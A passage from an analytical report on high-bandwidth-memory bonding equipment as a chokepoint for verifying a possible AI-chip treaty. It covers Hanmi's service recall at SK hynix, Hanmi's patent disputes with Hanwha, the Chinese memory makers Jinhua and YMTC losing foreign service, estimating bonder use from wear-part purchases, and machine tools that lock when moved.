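| January 2026 | Hanmi | 9.65 | Not stated | Company announcement |
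| January 2026 | Hanwha | About 10 | Not stated | Reported total, less Hanmi's part |
| June 2026 | Hanmi | 44.2 | About 15 | Company announcement |

The listed orders from March 2025 onwards total about 217 billion won, of which Hanmi received roughly 44%. The list is probably incomplete. In late 2025 The Elec expected SK hynix to order about 100 more bonders in March 2026, and such an order could change the shares considerably. Still, Hanmi, which had supplied nearly all of SK hynix's TC bonders, now had to share the business with two other firms.

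Hanwha also copied the service arrangement that had made Hanmi useful. On 27 May 2025 it opened a technology centre near SK hynix's Icheon site, with development and service staff, and announced the opening on the day DIGITIMES reported the return of Hanmi's engineers. Hanmi responded in June by forming a team of more than 50 specialists for its latest bonder. It added an office at Icheon that year and another in February 2026 at Cheongju, where SK hynix has more HBM production, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Opens Cheongju Office...Strengthening Cooperation Near SK hynix*.

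A second supplier was cheap insurance for SK hynix. Hanwha's first 12 machines cost about 3.5 billion won each, compared with an estimated 3 billion for Hanmi's, so SK hynix paid perhaps 6 billion won extra. The comparison is approximate because the machines differ. DIGITIMES cited a forecast of 50 trillion won for the sector by the end of 2025. If that was the year's HBM market and SK hynix held 65% of it, the firm was selling about 89 billion won of HBM a day, and the extra 6 billion won equaled less than two hours of sales. A buyer with sales that large should pay for an alternative even if it thinks its main supplier is unlikely to withdraw engineers again.

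For the same reason, a threat to withdraw service tends to work best the first time, when the buyer is most dependent and least prepared. Hanmi got an order in May 2025, although SK hynix was expanding and might have placed it anyway. A second recall would have affected fewer machines. By late 2025 SK hynix was using about 50 bonders for HBM4, according to TrendForce, and roughly half of them came from ASMPT, so Hanmi could have withdrawn engineers from at most about 25. None of the 50 came from Hanwha, even though it had received orders that spring, so a new supplier's machines may take some time to reach the newest products.

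The recall doesn't appear to have hurt Hanmi much. Its total sales rose from 558.9 billion won in 2024 to 576.7 billion in 2025. Sales in the first quarter of 2026 were 65.5% lower than a year earlier, but Hong attributes the fall to customers delaying orders while they changed over to HBM4. In October 2026 SK hynix gave Hanmi a plaque thanking it for its help with HBM production, as 이 reported in *한미반도체, SK하이닉스서 감사패…HBM 10년 동맹 인정*. Hanwha's sales of chip equipment also grew, more than doubling from a year earlier to 84.8 billion won in the third quarter of 2026, according to 조 in *한화세미텍, 신임 대표이사에 김진우 사업총괄…HBM 장비사업 강화*.

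This kind of diversification reduces a monitor's ability to deny bonding more than its ability to observe it. No single maker can now interrupt all of SK hynix's bonding by recalling its staff, though more makers have engineers at or near the plants. But each maker's engineers mainly know their own machines, so a monitor that wanted a full count of the bonders at SK hynix would need records from Hanmi, Hanwha and ASMPT, and help from more than one of the makers' home jurisdictions.

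### The patent suits

Hanmi could also use its patents to put pressure on SK hynix, because a court ruling could deprive SK hynix of its second supplier, Hanwha. Hanmi sued Hanwha for 24 billion won in December 2024, accusing it of copying the design of Hanmi's bonders, including an arrangement of four bond heads in two modules. The Asia Business Daily warned in March 2025 that a defeat for Hanwha could disrupt SK hynix's supply of bonders. Hanwha responded in May by asking Korea's patent tribunal to cancel two of Hanmi's patents, and in October it filed its own infringement suit.

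Hanwha's suit concerns flux, the chemical that removes oxide from the joints before bonding. Its three patents cover a way to check that the flux is even, the light used for that check and a device that levels the flux. The light Hanwha claims is blue, with wavelengths of 400 to 500 nanometres. According to 김 in *한미반도체 "TC 본더 원조는 우리*, Hanmi replied at the first hearing, on 9 April 2026, that its machines use white light and that its software examines an area instead of counting individual points. Hanwha answers that white light contains blue light.

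The court had planned technical presentations for a fourth hearing on 3 November 2026, but postponed it because both firms had accepted mediation. The patent tribunal had proposed mediation in October, according to 권 (2026), in *한미반도체 VS 한화세미텍, TC본더 특허분쟁 조정 돌입…재판 연기*. A mediated agreement would have the same force as a settlement in court, but it is not known what terms it might contain or whether it would cover all the cases. In June 2025 two other Korean equipment makers settled through the tribunal's mediation, agreeing to share patent rights and resume a supply contract.

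Even if one side clearly won the patent dispute, SK hynix could probably keep using the bonders already in its plants. Tsai and Kuo, in *Hanwha Semitech and Hanmi Semiconductor escalate HBM equipment patent dispute*, expect that a ban on manufacture and sale would apply only after the ruling and would not cover machines already delivered. A patent therefore threatens only a customer's future purchases. It would be even less effective against a government that was secretly copying bonders for its own use, because that government could ignore a South Korean court's ruling.

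### What carries over to a state that expects a boycott

SK hynix could respond to Hanmi by buying from Hanwha and ASMPT. If every jurisdiction with a bonder maker joined a treaty boycott, the target would have to smuggle machines or make its own. In May 2025 TrendForce relayed an unconfirmed report that Hanmi would stop shipping TC bonders to China; according to the report, only one Chinese firm was a possible replacement.

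Hanwha had more than 30 years' experience with related equipment when it began to develop a TC bonder in 2020, and it won its first SK hynix contract about five years later. Five years is therefore a sensible first guess at how long it takes to create a new supplier, but only a rough one. A state programme could save time by taking existing bonders apart, and it would not have to satisfy a customer as demanding as SK hynix, but it might lack the foreign motors, cameras and controllers that a Korean firm can order freely.

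A treaty boycott would also last longer than Hanmi's recall and cover parts and software as well as engineers. Hanmi was trying to win business and could stop when it got some. The treaty parties would have to continue the boycott until the target complied, while the toolmakers lost sales. Hanmi could risk a quarrel with SK hynix partly because Micron wanted its machines. A toolmaker without another large customer would probably need an order from its government, or compensation, before it took the same risk.

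On the other hand, a state planning to break a treaty can prepare for years. It can stock up on spare parts, have its technicians learn repairs from visiting engineers, and spread its orders across several makers before any of them has a reason to refuse. SK hynix had taken some of these steps without expecting a boycott. Such a state can also accept losses that SK hynix could not, because if half its stacks failed, it would waste a lot of memory but would not lose Nvidia's business.

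The biggest difference is that Hanmi knew where SK hynix's machines were and already had engineers beside them. An undeclared packaging plant would have to operate without resident engineers from the start, so a recall would not affect it. It would still need parts such as heaters, and the easiest way to get them might be to order too many for a declared plant owned by the same state. Engineers working at the declared plant would have a fair chance of noticing that the extra heaters were never installed there, but only if the monitor had left the engineers in place.

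## Chinese chip plants that lost foreign service in 2018 and 2022

Hanmi's recall lasted about six weeks and probably left SK hynix free to buy parts. Two Chinese memory makers faced longer and harsher cutoffs. Fujian Jinhua lost its American suppliers in 2018, and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) lost American service in 2022. Both run wafer plants, where most machines are very different from bonders, but their experience is the closest evidence of how a state would cope if foreign toolmakers refused to serve it. Jinhua stopped production within months, while YMTC kept producing and now ranks third in the world in shipments of NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones and solid-state drives.

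### Fujian Jinhua

Jinhua started in 2016 with state money and built a $6 billion DRAM plant in Jinjiang, on China's south-eastern coast. The Taiwanese chipmaker United Microelectronics (UMC) was its partner for the production process. According to *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018), a Bloomberg report published by Caixin, a pilot line was making 5,000 usable wafers a month just before the cut-off, and Jinhua was within months of a deadline to begin full production at about 60,000. So most of the planned capacity still depended on machines that engineers had to install and qualify, which means testing and adjusting them until they make good chips reliably.

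On 30 October 2018 the United States added Jinhua to its Entity List, which requires exporters to get a licence before supplying a named firm. The US Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) noted that the firm was "nearing completion of substantial production capacity". Engineers from Applied Materials left on the day of the announcement, and two other American toolmakers, KLA and Lam Research, recalled theirs. ASML, the Dutch maker of the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on wafers, pulled out within days and abandoned its work on a second line. UMC suspended its research for Jinhua on 31 October.

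It is unclear how much the pilot line produced that November. Caixin describes silent factories but also reports that Jinhua intended to continue production and that the Chinese toolmaker Naura was still shipping equipment. By early 2019, more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent were back in Taiwan. Jinhua was running out of imported materials and would halt production by March, according to a Financial Times report cited in Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*.

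That is four or five months after the listing, but the interval does not show how long the tools could run without their makers. Yicai Global's *US Chip Giant Micron Settles IP Dispute With China's Jinhua* attributes the stoppage to UMC's withdrawal, the Financial Times emphasised materials, and neither mentions a broken machine. A plant without materials stops even if every tool works, so Jinhua's tools might have run for much longer.

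Jinhua later recovered. *JHICC CA4S8G16V 8Gb DDR4 Memory Functional Analysis*, published by TechInsights in October 2025, examines a chip made on Jinhua's own 25-nanometre process. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) puts Jinhua's output at 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, with about 90% going to Huawei. That is at least eight times the pilot line's output but below the original plan.

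The date of the restart is not public, and the output figure probably comes from anonymous sources, as most of the capacity figures in that survey do. Taking a chip apart shows that a plant works but not how much it makes. The engineers who left in 2018 could have seen the lines restart if they had still been visiting the plant.

### Yangtze Memory and other plants

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking tools to China and barred Americans from supporting advanced plants there without a licence. Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on export controls, told Congress that American companies then stopped all maintenance at those plants, including remote support (McGuire 2025, in *Protecting the Foundation*).

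The withdrawals began on 12 October, according to *Major US fab toolmakers withdrawing staff from China plants* (Han and Ke). SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker* reported that KLA and Lam pulled dozens of support staff out of YMTC and paused upgrades to its tools. YMTC let some core employees with American citizenship resign. Americans reportedly also left CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker (Evertiq). The United States put YMTC on the Entity List that December.

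Observers expected serious damage. Tom's Hardware wrote in *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* that supply was secure for the moment, but that YMTC would eventually have to scale down if its own staff could not repair the tools. TrendForce warned in *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory's Efforts at Tech Catch Up* (2022) that the firm's attempt to catch up with foreign rivals might fail.

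YMTC lost 19.2 billion yuan on revenue of 18.7 billion in 2023, according to Global Times' *Chinese chipmaker YMTC files for $4.6 billion STAR market IPO* (2026). But memory prices had collapsed worldwide, so the loss is weak evidence of problems with its tools. By early 2025 YMTC was selling a new generation of NAND, which TechInsights found in a consumer drive and described in *China Enters 2025 with Big Memory Breakthroughs* (2025). In the first quarter of 2026, YMTC earned 33.4 billion yuan on revenue of 47 billion.

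High prices inflated that profit. Market share is a better guide because a general price rise lifts every maker's revenue. YMTC's share of world NAND revenue rose from 9% to 14% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. Its two plants can now process about 200,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware's *China's YMTC aims to become the world's largest NAND maker* (2026) also reports that they were running at 98% of capacity, although a firm could keep that percentage high by leaving machines that no longer work out of its stated capacity.

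CXMT also announced mass production on its fifth-generation process in September 2026, having worked with Chinese toolmakers on the critical steps (The Business Times' *China's CXMT says new memory chip platform enters mass production* (2026)). Its share of world DRAM revenue reached 9% in the third quarter, up from 5% a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). CXMT is weaker evidence than YMTC because it was not on the Entity List as of November 2025.

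### Installation and steady production

Comparing Jinhua with YMTC suggests that a plant still installing and qualifying tools is far more vulnerable to losing foreign service than one in steady production. But Jinhua also lost its process partner, its materials and ASML, so the comparison alone is weak evidence.

Events inside each plant are more informative. At Jinhua, work on the second line stopped within days, while the pilot line apparently had enough materials to continue for some months. At YMTC, the American suppliers stopped installing new tools in the same week that they suspended support for the old ones (Mezha's *American suppliers have suspended work with a major Chinese manufacturer* (2022), relaying The Wall Street Journal). YMTC went on making chips with the tools it had. The owner, the suppliers and the law were the same for the new and old tools, so this comparison supports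 the hypothesis better than any comparison between the two firms.

An unfinished plant is vulnerable to losing foreign service because some of its machines have not arrived and its staff have not yet learned to get good output from the ones that have. The Chinese cases don't show how much each problem mattered. A state that had already smuggled bonders into an undeclared plant would face only the second problem, and could reduce it by training technicians at a declared plant with the same model of bonder.

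The exposure is also temporary. YMTC began building a third plant in Wuhan in September 2025 and was installing equipment there by early 2026, according to China Daily, with production due to start around the end of the year. Jinhua also eventually expanded far beyond its pilot line. Withdrawing service during installation therefore seems to make the owner lose years of production, but it does not stop the plant permanently. The length of the delay is hard to estimate because the 2023 slump would have discouraged YMTC from expanding anyway.

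### How YMTC kept its tools running

Continued foreign supply is probably a large part of the answer. McGuire testified that the Netherlands and Japan largely do not restrict servicing, and that their toolmakers still have staff on site at advanced Chinese plants, including those of Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. He thinks China probably could not keep its older ASML lithography machines running without ASML's help. He had reason to stress the importance of that help, because he was arguing for a ban on allied servicing, which a pending American bill, the MATCH Act, would impose. Still, the sales figures he cites are consistent with his view. Between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese firms that American toolmakers could not supply.

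American supply did not end completely either. McGuire cites a congressional investigation that found YMTC among the top thirty customers of every major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker in 2022–2024. Some of those sales came before the October 2022 rules, but until December 2024 foreign subsidiaries of American toolmakers could sell certain equipment to some listed plants without a licence. YMTC was therefore never as isolated as the target of a treaty boycott would be.

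Stockpiled parts probably helped at first. Jinhua had little warning, and Applied Materials was still shipping it components six weeks before the listing. YMTC had four years to learn from Jinhua's example, though the size of its stock is unknown. Chinese firms can buy on a large scale, as when their purchases of ASML's most capable permitted lithography machines rose from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022 to 90 in 2024. A stockpile could easily explain how YMTC got through 2023, but it would have to be very large to cover four years at high output.

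Local staff are another possible explanation. Lam removed its American engineers from China and told its American employees to stop serving customers there (S&P Global). This presumably left Chinese engineers who knew the same machines and could change employers. A commentary in the Hindustan Times (2026) cites a lithography specialist who expects that if ASML has to stop servicing its tools in China, a Chinese rival would probably take over the tools, hire ASML's local staff and take some of the machines apart to study them. That is a prediction about lithography, and there is no public count of former Lam or KLA engineers at YMTC. There is even less evidence for independent repairers, since the reports on YMTC and Jinhua do not name any.

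There is better evidence that YMTC replaced foreign parts and tools with Chinese ones. The South China Morning Post reported that YMTC was working with Chinese toolmakers on substitutes for crucial parts in its Lam machines. Chinese suppliers' share of the country's spending on chipmaking tools has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to an estimate in the Hindustan Times commentary. But as late as 2025, YMTC's Chinese equipment had not reached the high yields needed to make chips cheaply (Bamboo Works' *YMTC prepares for IPO* (2025)). Stockpiles, local staff and foreign help probably kept YMTC going for the first year or two, until Chinese parts could replace some of the American ones.

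### What changes for bonders

Bonders should keep working longer than wafer tools without their makers' support, for several reasons. Their physics is simpler. A TC bonder works to an accuracy of about 2 micrometres, while an advanced etching machine carves silicon with plasma and has to stop at the right layer of atoms. A wafer plant also needs dozens of kinds of machine, as IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* explains, and losing all the machines of one kind can stop the whole line. The bonders in a packaging plant mostly do the same job, so each failure removes only a little capacity, and technicians can move parts between them. Whole bonders are also cheap enough to buy as spares, at about 3 billion won (a little over $2 million) each, while IAPS puts wafer tools at $5 million to nearly $400 million.

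Domestic substitutes should also arrive sooner. IAPS judges that China has matched foreign equipment only in simpler work such as packaging and testing. Even that may overstate China's progress on HBM. CXMT's HBM3E yield is reportedly 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK hynix, though these figures do not show how much of the gap comes from stacking rather than from the memory dies. TC bonders also have more makers than advanced lithography machines, but this helps China only if at least one maker stays outside the boycott.

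By contrast, frequent product changes make a plant vulnerable to the loss of foreign service again, because each one puts part of the plant back into qualification. A new generation of HBM can bring thinner dies, closer bumps and more layers, all of which require new settings and sometimes a new bond head. SK hynix moved from HBM3E to HBM4 within about a year of Hanmi's recall. NAND makers can change products more slowly, and most of what YMTC ships still has 160 or 232 layers, although its newest chip has 294. A state that only wanted accelerators for its own use could avoid the problem by making the same HBM stack for years, but it would fall behind.

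YMTC's experience also provides direct evidence about one kind of bonding. The company makes the memory cells and control circuits of its chips on separate wafers, then bonds the wafers together, so it must have kept its wafer bonders working, or replaced them, throughout the four years since the American withdrawal. The reports don't name the makers of those bonders, and a European or Japanese maker could probably have kept servicing them. Bonding whole wafers also differs from stacking single dies, so the case shows only that losing American service did not stop wafer bonding.

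### A range for unserviced running time

The estimates below define unserviced running time as the time it takes for a plant's output of good stacks to fall by half. They assume that the plant uses TC bonders, has ordinary stocks of spares and receives a steady supply of film and other materials. Without that supply, a plant could stop within months, as Jinhua did.

| Situation when the boycott begins | Time until good output halves | Main basis |
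|---|---|---|
| Tools still in installation or qualification | No large output to lose; probably months to years of delay | Second line at Jinhua; halted installations at YMTC |
| Steady production of one product, with every maker in the boycott | One to four years | Simple model of spares and failures; physics of bonders |
| The same, but the plant must change to a new HBM generation | Six months to two years | Judgement, from the need to qualify again |
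| Steady production, with some foreign makers still providing service | More than four years | YMTC since October 2022 |

The estimate of one to four years matters most for a treaty boycott. The earlier model of 100 bonders gave 20 months without cannibalisation and about four years with it. Halving or doubling the assumed failure rate widens that range to between ten months and eight years. The longest times require both durable parts and complete freedom to swap them, so four years is a sensible upper end for an unprepared owner. One year is a cautious lower end, since YMTC kept more complicated machines running for longer, though with some foreign help. An owner that had a large stockpile or had learned to copy the heaters could exceed four years.

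YMTC's maintenance records could narrow the range by showing how many of the Lam and KLA machines installed before October 2022 still run, how fast they process wafers, and where each replacement part came from. Records for the KLA machines would be especially useful, because Chinese firms make no real substitute for the most advanced inspection tools. YMTC has no reason to release these records, but treaty parties could learn more about bonders from a trial in their own countries. A willing memory maker could run 30 TC bonders for a year without service, parts or software from their maker and log every failure. At the failure rate assumed in the model, about 18 heaters, cameras and control boards would fail. About 9 would fail at half that rate and about 36 at double, so a year should be enough to tell which rate is closest. The log would also show which repairs the plant's own technicians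 could finish.

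## Wear parts as a measure of how much a bonder is used

Some parts of a bonder wear out with use. Technicians replace these wear parts on a schedule, usually after a certain number of bonds, whereas heaters and cameras fail at irregular intervals. A monitor who knew how many wear parts a plant had bought could therefore estimate how many bonds it had made, without entering the plant or reading its machines' logs. Wear parts are useful mainly for this kind of monitoring rather than as leverage, because local firms can make many of them if foreign suppliers withhold them.

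### What bonders consume

A wire bonder connects a die to its package with fine metal wire. It feeds the wire through a capillary, a small ceramic tube whose tip presses the wire onto the metal pad and gradually wears and clogs. Most ordinary chips and much flash memory need capillaries, but HBM doesn't, because its connections run through the silicon. A monitor can therefore learn about packaging in general from capillary sales, but almost nothing about accelerators. That may change a little, because Kulicke and Soffa's *2025 Annual Report* forecasts that a process using upright wires to connect stacked memory dies will reach high-volume production in late 2026.

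When a die bonder or TC bonder lifts a die off its tape, an ejector needle pushes the die up from below and a collet (a soft or hard suction tip) picks it up from above. Both parts wear out, and a worn needle or collet can crack a die. Memory dies for HBM are so thin that a plant may peel them off with a stepped block instead of needles.

In a TC bonder, the bond-head nozzle is the tool that touches the die. Fouling and repeated heating wear it out. The ceramic heater behind it goes through the same heating cycles but usually stays in place until it fails, so it is more like a spare part than a wear part.

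| Part | Machines | Suppliers | What an order suggests about HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capillary | Wire bonders | Kulicke and Soffa; rivals in consumables include PECO, Small Precision Tools and Chaozhou Three-Circle | Almost nothing |
| Pick-up collet | Die bonders and TC bonders | Micro-Mechanics and other specialists; bonder makers | Little, unless the size matches an HBM die |
| Ejector needle | Die bonders, some TC bonders | Specialist toolmakers | Little |
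| Bond-head nozzle | TC bonders | Bonder makers, possibly independent workshops | A good deal, if the size matches an HBM die |
| Ceramic heater | TC bonders | Mostly the bonder's maker | That someone is running a TC bonder, but not on what |

A part's life and price are harder to estimate. Kulicke and Soffa reports its sales of tools, spare parts and services as a single sum, so nobody can work out the price of a capillary from it. A part's life varies with the wire or film, the temperature and how much wear the owner will accept. Kulicke and Soffa says that makers of consumables compete on product life, among other things, so next year's part may last longer than one measured this year.

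### What the toolmakers' accounts show

If wear-part sales follow the number of chips packaged, the sellers' revenue from those parts should rise and fall with packaging volume rather than with purchases of new machines. Kulicke and Soffa says this is true of its aftermarket segment, which sells tools, spare parts and services.

The comparison below comes from *Segment Information*, a note to Kulicke and Soffa's accounts, and from Stock Analysis' *Micro-Mechanics (Holdings) Ltd. (MCRNF)*. Figures for the latest quarter come from OpenCapital's *Kulicke & Soffa Industries KLIC APS* and Micro-Mechanics' *Condensed Interim Financial Statements for Third Quarter and 9 Months* (2026). Kulicke and Soffa's financial year ends around the start of October, and Micro-Mechanics' ends at the end of June. Ball bonding is the most common kind of wire bonding.

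| Sales, with change on a year earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulicke and Soffa, ball-bonding machines | $287.5m | $357.8m (+24%) | $293.0m (−18%) | $160.2m (+142%) |
| Kulicke and Soffa, aftermarket | $160.7m | $160.0m (−0.4%) | $156.1m (−2.4%) | $40.3m (+7.4%) |
| Micro-Mechanics, all products | S$67.0m (−19%) | S$57.9m (−14%) | S$63.4m in the year to March (+9%) | S$18.6m (+16%) |

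Aftermarket sales are much steadier than machine sales, as they should be if they depend on use. In the latest quarter, machine sales more than doubled while aftermarket sales rose by 7%. These figures are approximate, because OpenCapital's segment figures add up to about $5 million less than the $242.6 million total in Kulicke and Soffa (2026). A firm's total revenue is not a useful measure of how much its bonders are used. Kulicke and Soffa's customers surely did not bond 81% more chips in the 2026 financial year, but its revenue grew by that much, according to finanzen.ch's *Kulicke Soffa Industries hat die Zahlen zum jüngsten Quartal vorgelegt* (2026).

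But steady aftermarket sales are only weak evidence that those sales accurately track use. Kulicke and Soffa told its shareholders that customers had been using its installed machines more heavily over the past three years. ASMPT's *Annual Report 2025* also mentions high utilisation at packaging contractors in China, and customers with headquarters in China account for more than half of Kulicke and Soffa's revenue. The company's aftermarket sales should therefore have risen in 2025, but they fell. Average weekly sales fell by 4.3%, more than the annual total did, because that financial year had 53 weeks.

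Kulicke and Soffa blames lower sales of spare parts and services, and lower prices for bonding tools. If prices fall by a tenth while a plant wears out a tenth more capillaries, revenue hardly changes, so a monitor would need the number of parts sold, by type. Customers may also have bought more parts from Chinese rivals, which even a correct count of Kulicke and Soffa's own parts would have missed.

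Sales at Micro-Mechanics, a Singapore maker of small precision tools, provide a second test, but they are hard to interpret. They fell by 30% between the 2022 and 2024 financial years. In 2024 they fell by 14% while Kulicke and Soffa's aftermarket sales barely changed, so at least one of the two did not track packaging volume closely. The two differed partly because Micro-Mechanics also sells parts for wafer-making equipment. Rubber products, the category that would include soft pick-up tips, make up only about 29.6% of its revenue, according to The Edge Singapore.

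Both firms' figures suggest that sales of wear parts lag sales of machines. Kulicke and Soffa's machine sales recovered in 2024, but Micro-Mechanics did not grow again until the following year, and Kulicke and Soffa's aftermarket sales took longer still. Plants may have installed machines some months before they had enough work for them, or used up old stocks of parts before buying more. One cycle at two firms is too little data to estimate the length of the lag.

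Accounting adds smaller distortions. Kulicke and Soffa books a sale when it ships consumables to a distributor, whether or not the distributor has resold them. It also replaces defective parts of new machines under a one-year warranty, so those parts may never appear as sales. One advantage of consumables over bonders is that the maker can generally count the sale without waiting for the customer's formal acceptance. The Asia Business Daily's *CGSI* relays a broker's view that late recognition of revenue from TC bonders in Korea depressed Hanmi's results in early 2026, which had little to do with how heavily bonders were being used.

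Revenue at Hanmi's Taiwanese subsidiary is more closely tied to HBM, but it is a much noisier measure of bonder use. *Hanmi Taiwan posts record growth as demand for maintenance services* (Chen and Chen) reports that the subsidiary took in the equivalent of 76% of its 2024 revenue in the first three months of 2025, three times its average quarter in 2024. The headline credits maintenance and component sales, but Hanmi's customers in Taiwan are unlikely to have tripled their bonding that quickly. Taiwan accounted for half of Hanmi's sales in the first half of 2025, according to another headline in DIGITIMES's *News tagged Hanmi*. New machines need installation and a first stock of parts, and both would raise the subsidiary's revenue before the machines had bonded much. A monitor could easily have mistaken these initial purchases for heavy use of the machines.

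### From parts delivered to bonds made

The calculation itself is simple. If *D* is the number of parts delivered in a period, Δ*S* the increase in the plant's stock and *L* the average number of bonds per part, then the number of bonds made is

*B* = *L* × (*D* − Δ*S*).

The term in brackets is the number of parts consumed, *C*. When the errors in *L* and *C* are independent and not too large, they combine as

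(σ*B* / *B*)² ≈ (σ*L* / *L*)² + (σ*C* / *C*)²,

where σ is the standard deviation, the typical size of an error. Errors in the stock matter more over short periods, because the same miscount is then a larger share of what the plant consumed.

A line of 15 TC bonders, about the size of SK hynix's order from Hanmi in June 2026, makes about 100 million bonds a year if each machine places 1,000 dies an hour and runs about three-quarters of the time. If a bond-head nozzle lasts 250,000 bonds, give or take 30%, the line uses 400 nozzles a year, or 100 a quarter. That lifetime is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic, not a maker's rating. Suppose the monitor knows from the supplier exactly how many nozzles were delivered, but has to estimate how many were in stock at the start and end of each period. If each estimate is off by about 42 nozzles, the error in the number used is 42 × √2, or about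 60.

| Period and what the monitor knows | Nozzles consumed | Bonds made, millions | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter, stock estimated | 100 ± 60 | 25 ± 17 | 67% |
| A year, stock estimated | 400 ± 60 | 100 ± 34 | 34% |
| A quarter, stock counted to within 5 | 100 ± 7 | 25 ± 8 | 31% |
| A year, stock counted to within 5 | 400 ± 7 | 100 ± 30 | 30% |
| A year, stock counted, nozzle life known to within 10% | 400 ± 7 | 100 ± 10 | 10% |

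Counting the nozzles in the storeroom makes a quarterly estimate about as good as an annual one. Almost all the remaining error comes from uncertainty about how many bonds a nozzle lasts, which inspectors could measure by comparing some worn nozzles with the bond counts in the machines' logs. A monitor with access to the logs would need the nozzles mainly to check that nobody had altered the logs.

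The supplier may already have some of the stock figures. Kulicke and Soffa reviews the consumables held at customers' plants when it forecasts demand, and says those stocks are generally low. A monitor with access to these reviews could use them to estimate initial stocks instead of guessing.

### Idle or busy, legal work or HBM

An idle line still uses perhaps 20 nozzles a year for tests. If it received 400, it would add 380 to its stock, more than six times the assumed error. A year of deliveries would therefore distinguish an idle line from a busy one, unless the owner was deliberately hoarding. A single quarter would not be enough, because the difference between an idle line's 5 nozzles and a busy line's 100 is only about one and a half times the error, and routine restocking could explain it.

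Telling a half-busy line from a fully busy one is harder. A line that makes 50 million bonds with nozzles that last 125,000 bonds each uses 400 nozzles, as many as the line in the example. Comparing the same line over two years avoids this problem, because the unknown nozzle life cancels out if the product and the nozzle stay the same. But the closing stock of one year is the opening stock of the next, so a mistake in that figure counts twice. A drop from 400 nozzles to 200 would have an error of about 104, so it would suggest that the line was less busy but not prove it.

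A monitor cannot tell from the number of nozzles what the line was bonding. TC bonders also attach processors to their packages, and some ordinary server memory uses stacked DRAM. The nozzle drawings are more useful, because a nozzle generally has to fit the die it holds. If a plant that claimed to package phone processors ordered nozzles in the exact size of a known HBM die, a monitor would have good reason to visit. A plant that declared ordinary stacked memory would be a harder case, since its dies could be the same size.

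At a plant that openly makes HBM, the monitor would want to know whether the plant was making more than it declared, but the errors are far too large to tell. At 96 placements per accelerator, 100 million bonds make enough memory for about a million accelerators, before scrap. Even in the best case in the table, two standard deviations come to 20 million bonds, or memory for about 210,000 accelerators.

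Small undeclared sites would be even harder to detect. The single slow bonder that could stack memory for 13,000 accelerators a year would wear out only about five nozzles in that time, if they last as long as assumed. A declared plant that buys 400 could pass on five without anyone noticing. An undeclared copy of the whole 15-machine line would need another 400, too many to explain as ordinary restocking.

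### Stockpiles, reconditioned parts and copies

Stockpiling defeats the method if the monitor starts too late. A five-year supply for the example line is 2,000 nozzles, which would fit in a cabinet. Once the owner has them, deliveries can stop while the line runs at full speed, and the formula gives the right answer only if the monitor knows that the stock is shrinking. The monitor therefore needs to notice the stockpile when the owner orders it. Kulicke and Soffa treats its own stock of tools as excessive if it exceeds about 12 months of forecast demand, so an order for several years' supply would probably stand out to its sales staff. But an owner could spread the purchases over several suppliers and years. The jump in Hanmi Taiwan's revenue suggests that an owner could also hide them among the first orders for new machines.

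Reconditioning makes each part last longer than the monitor assumes. If a plant regrinds every nozzle once, doubling its life, 100 million bonds take only 200 new nozzles, and the monitor's estimate falls to 50 million. The owner can get a similar effect by running nozzles past their normal limit and accepting more scrap. If a local workshop also makes copies to replace 150 of the 200 new nozzles, foreign suppliers deliver only 50 a year. If the monitor's estimate of the plant's stock could be off by 60 nozzles, the monitor could not tell this line, running at full capacity, from an idle one.

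China already has capillary makers. Chaozhou Three-Circle is a Chinese company, and Kulicke and Soffa makes capillaries in China as well as in Israel. Customs records wouldn't include capillaries sent from a Chinese factory to a Chinese packaging plant, so a monitor would have to get the figures from the factory or its parent company. Kulicke and Soffa also sells consumables for other makers' machines, so a supplier can make parts for a bonder it didn't build. The company suspects that former employees in China gave trade secrets to a direct competitor, though it doesn't specify which products they concerned.

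It is less clear how many firms outside the bonder makers can produce good nozzles for HBM. A state that could package accelerators could probably learn to make the nozzles, which are flat pieces of ground ceramic. Heaters are harder to copy, and their deliveries would be harder to disguise, but there are too few of them to measure use. At the failure rate of 0.2 per machine per year assumed earlier, a line of 15 bonders would need about three heaters a year, and chance alone would often make that one or five.

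Almost all of these evasion methods make a busy line look idle, and only hoarding makes an idle line look busy. Low deliveries therefore shouldn't clear a plant of suspicion. Unexpectedly high deliveries deserve an explanation. The most innocent one is that the plant is stockpiling parts, which an inspector can check by counting the parts in the storeroom.

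## Machine tools that lock when moved, and software in packaging equipment

Purchases of wear parts can show a monitor roughly how heavily a plant uses its bonders, but not where the bonders are. Electronics inside a machine can record both. The best working example comes from machine tools, the computer-controlled lathes and milling machines that cut metal. Many Japanese machine tools stop working when someone moves them and don't restart until the maker resets them.

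### How the lock works

A precise machine tool can make parts for missiles or nuclear weapons, and its maker has little control over who buys it second-hand. In December 2007 Yamazaki Mazak, a Japanese maker, announced that it was fitting relocation detectors to every new machine. IndustryWeek's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility, Export Compliance* (2007) says the detectors were meant to prevent resale to countries and businesses barred under American and Japanese export law. Vernyi's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance* reports that the head of Mazak's American subsidiary accepted that some buyers might worry about resale value.

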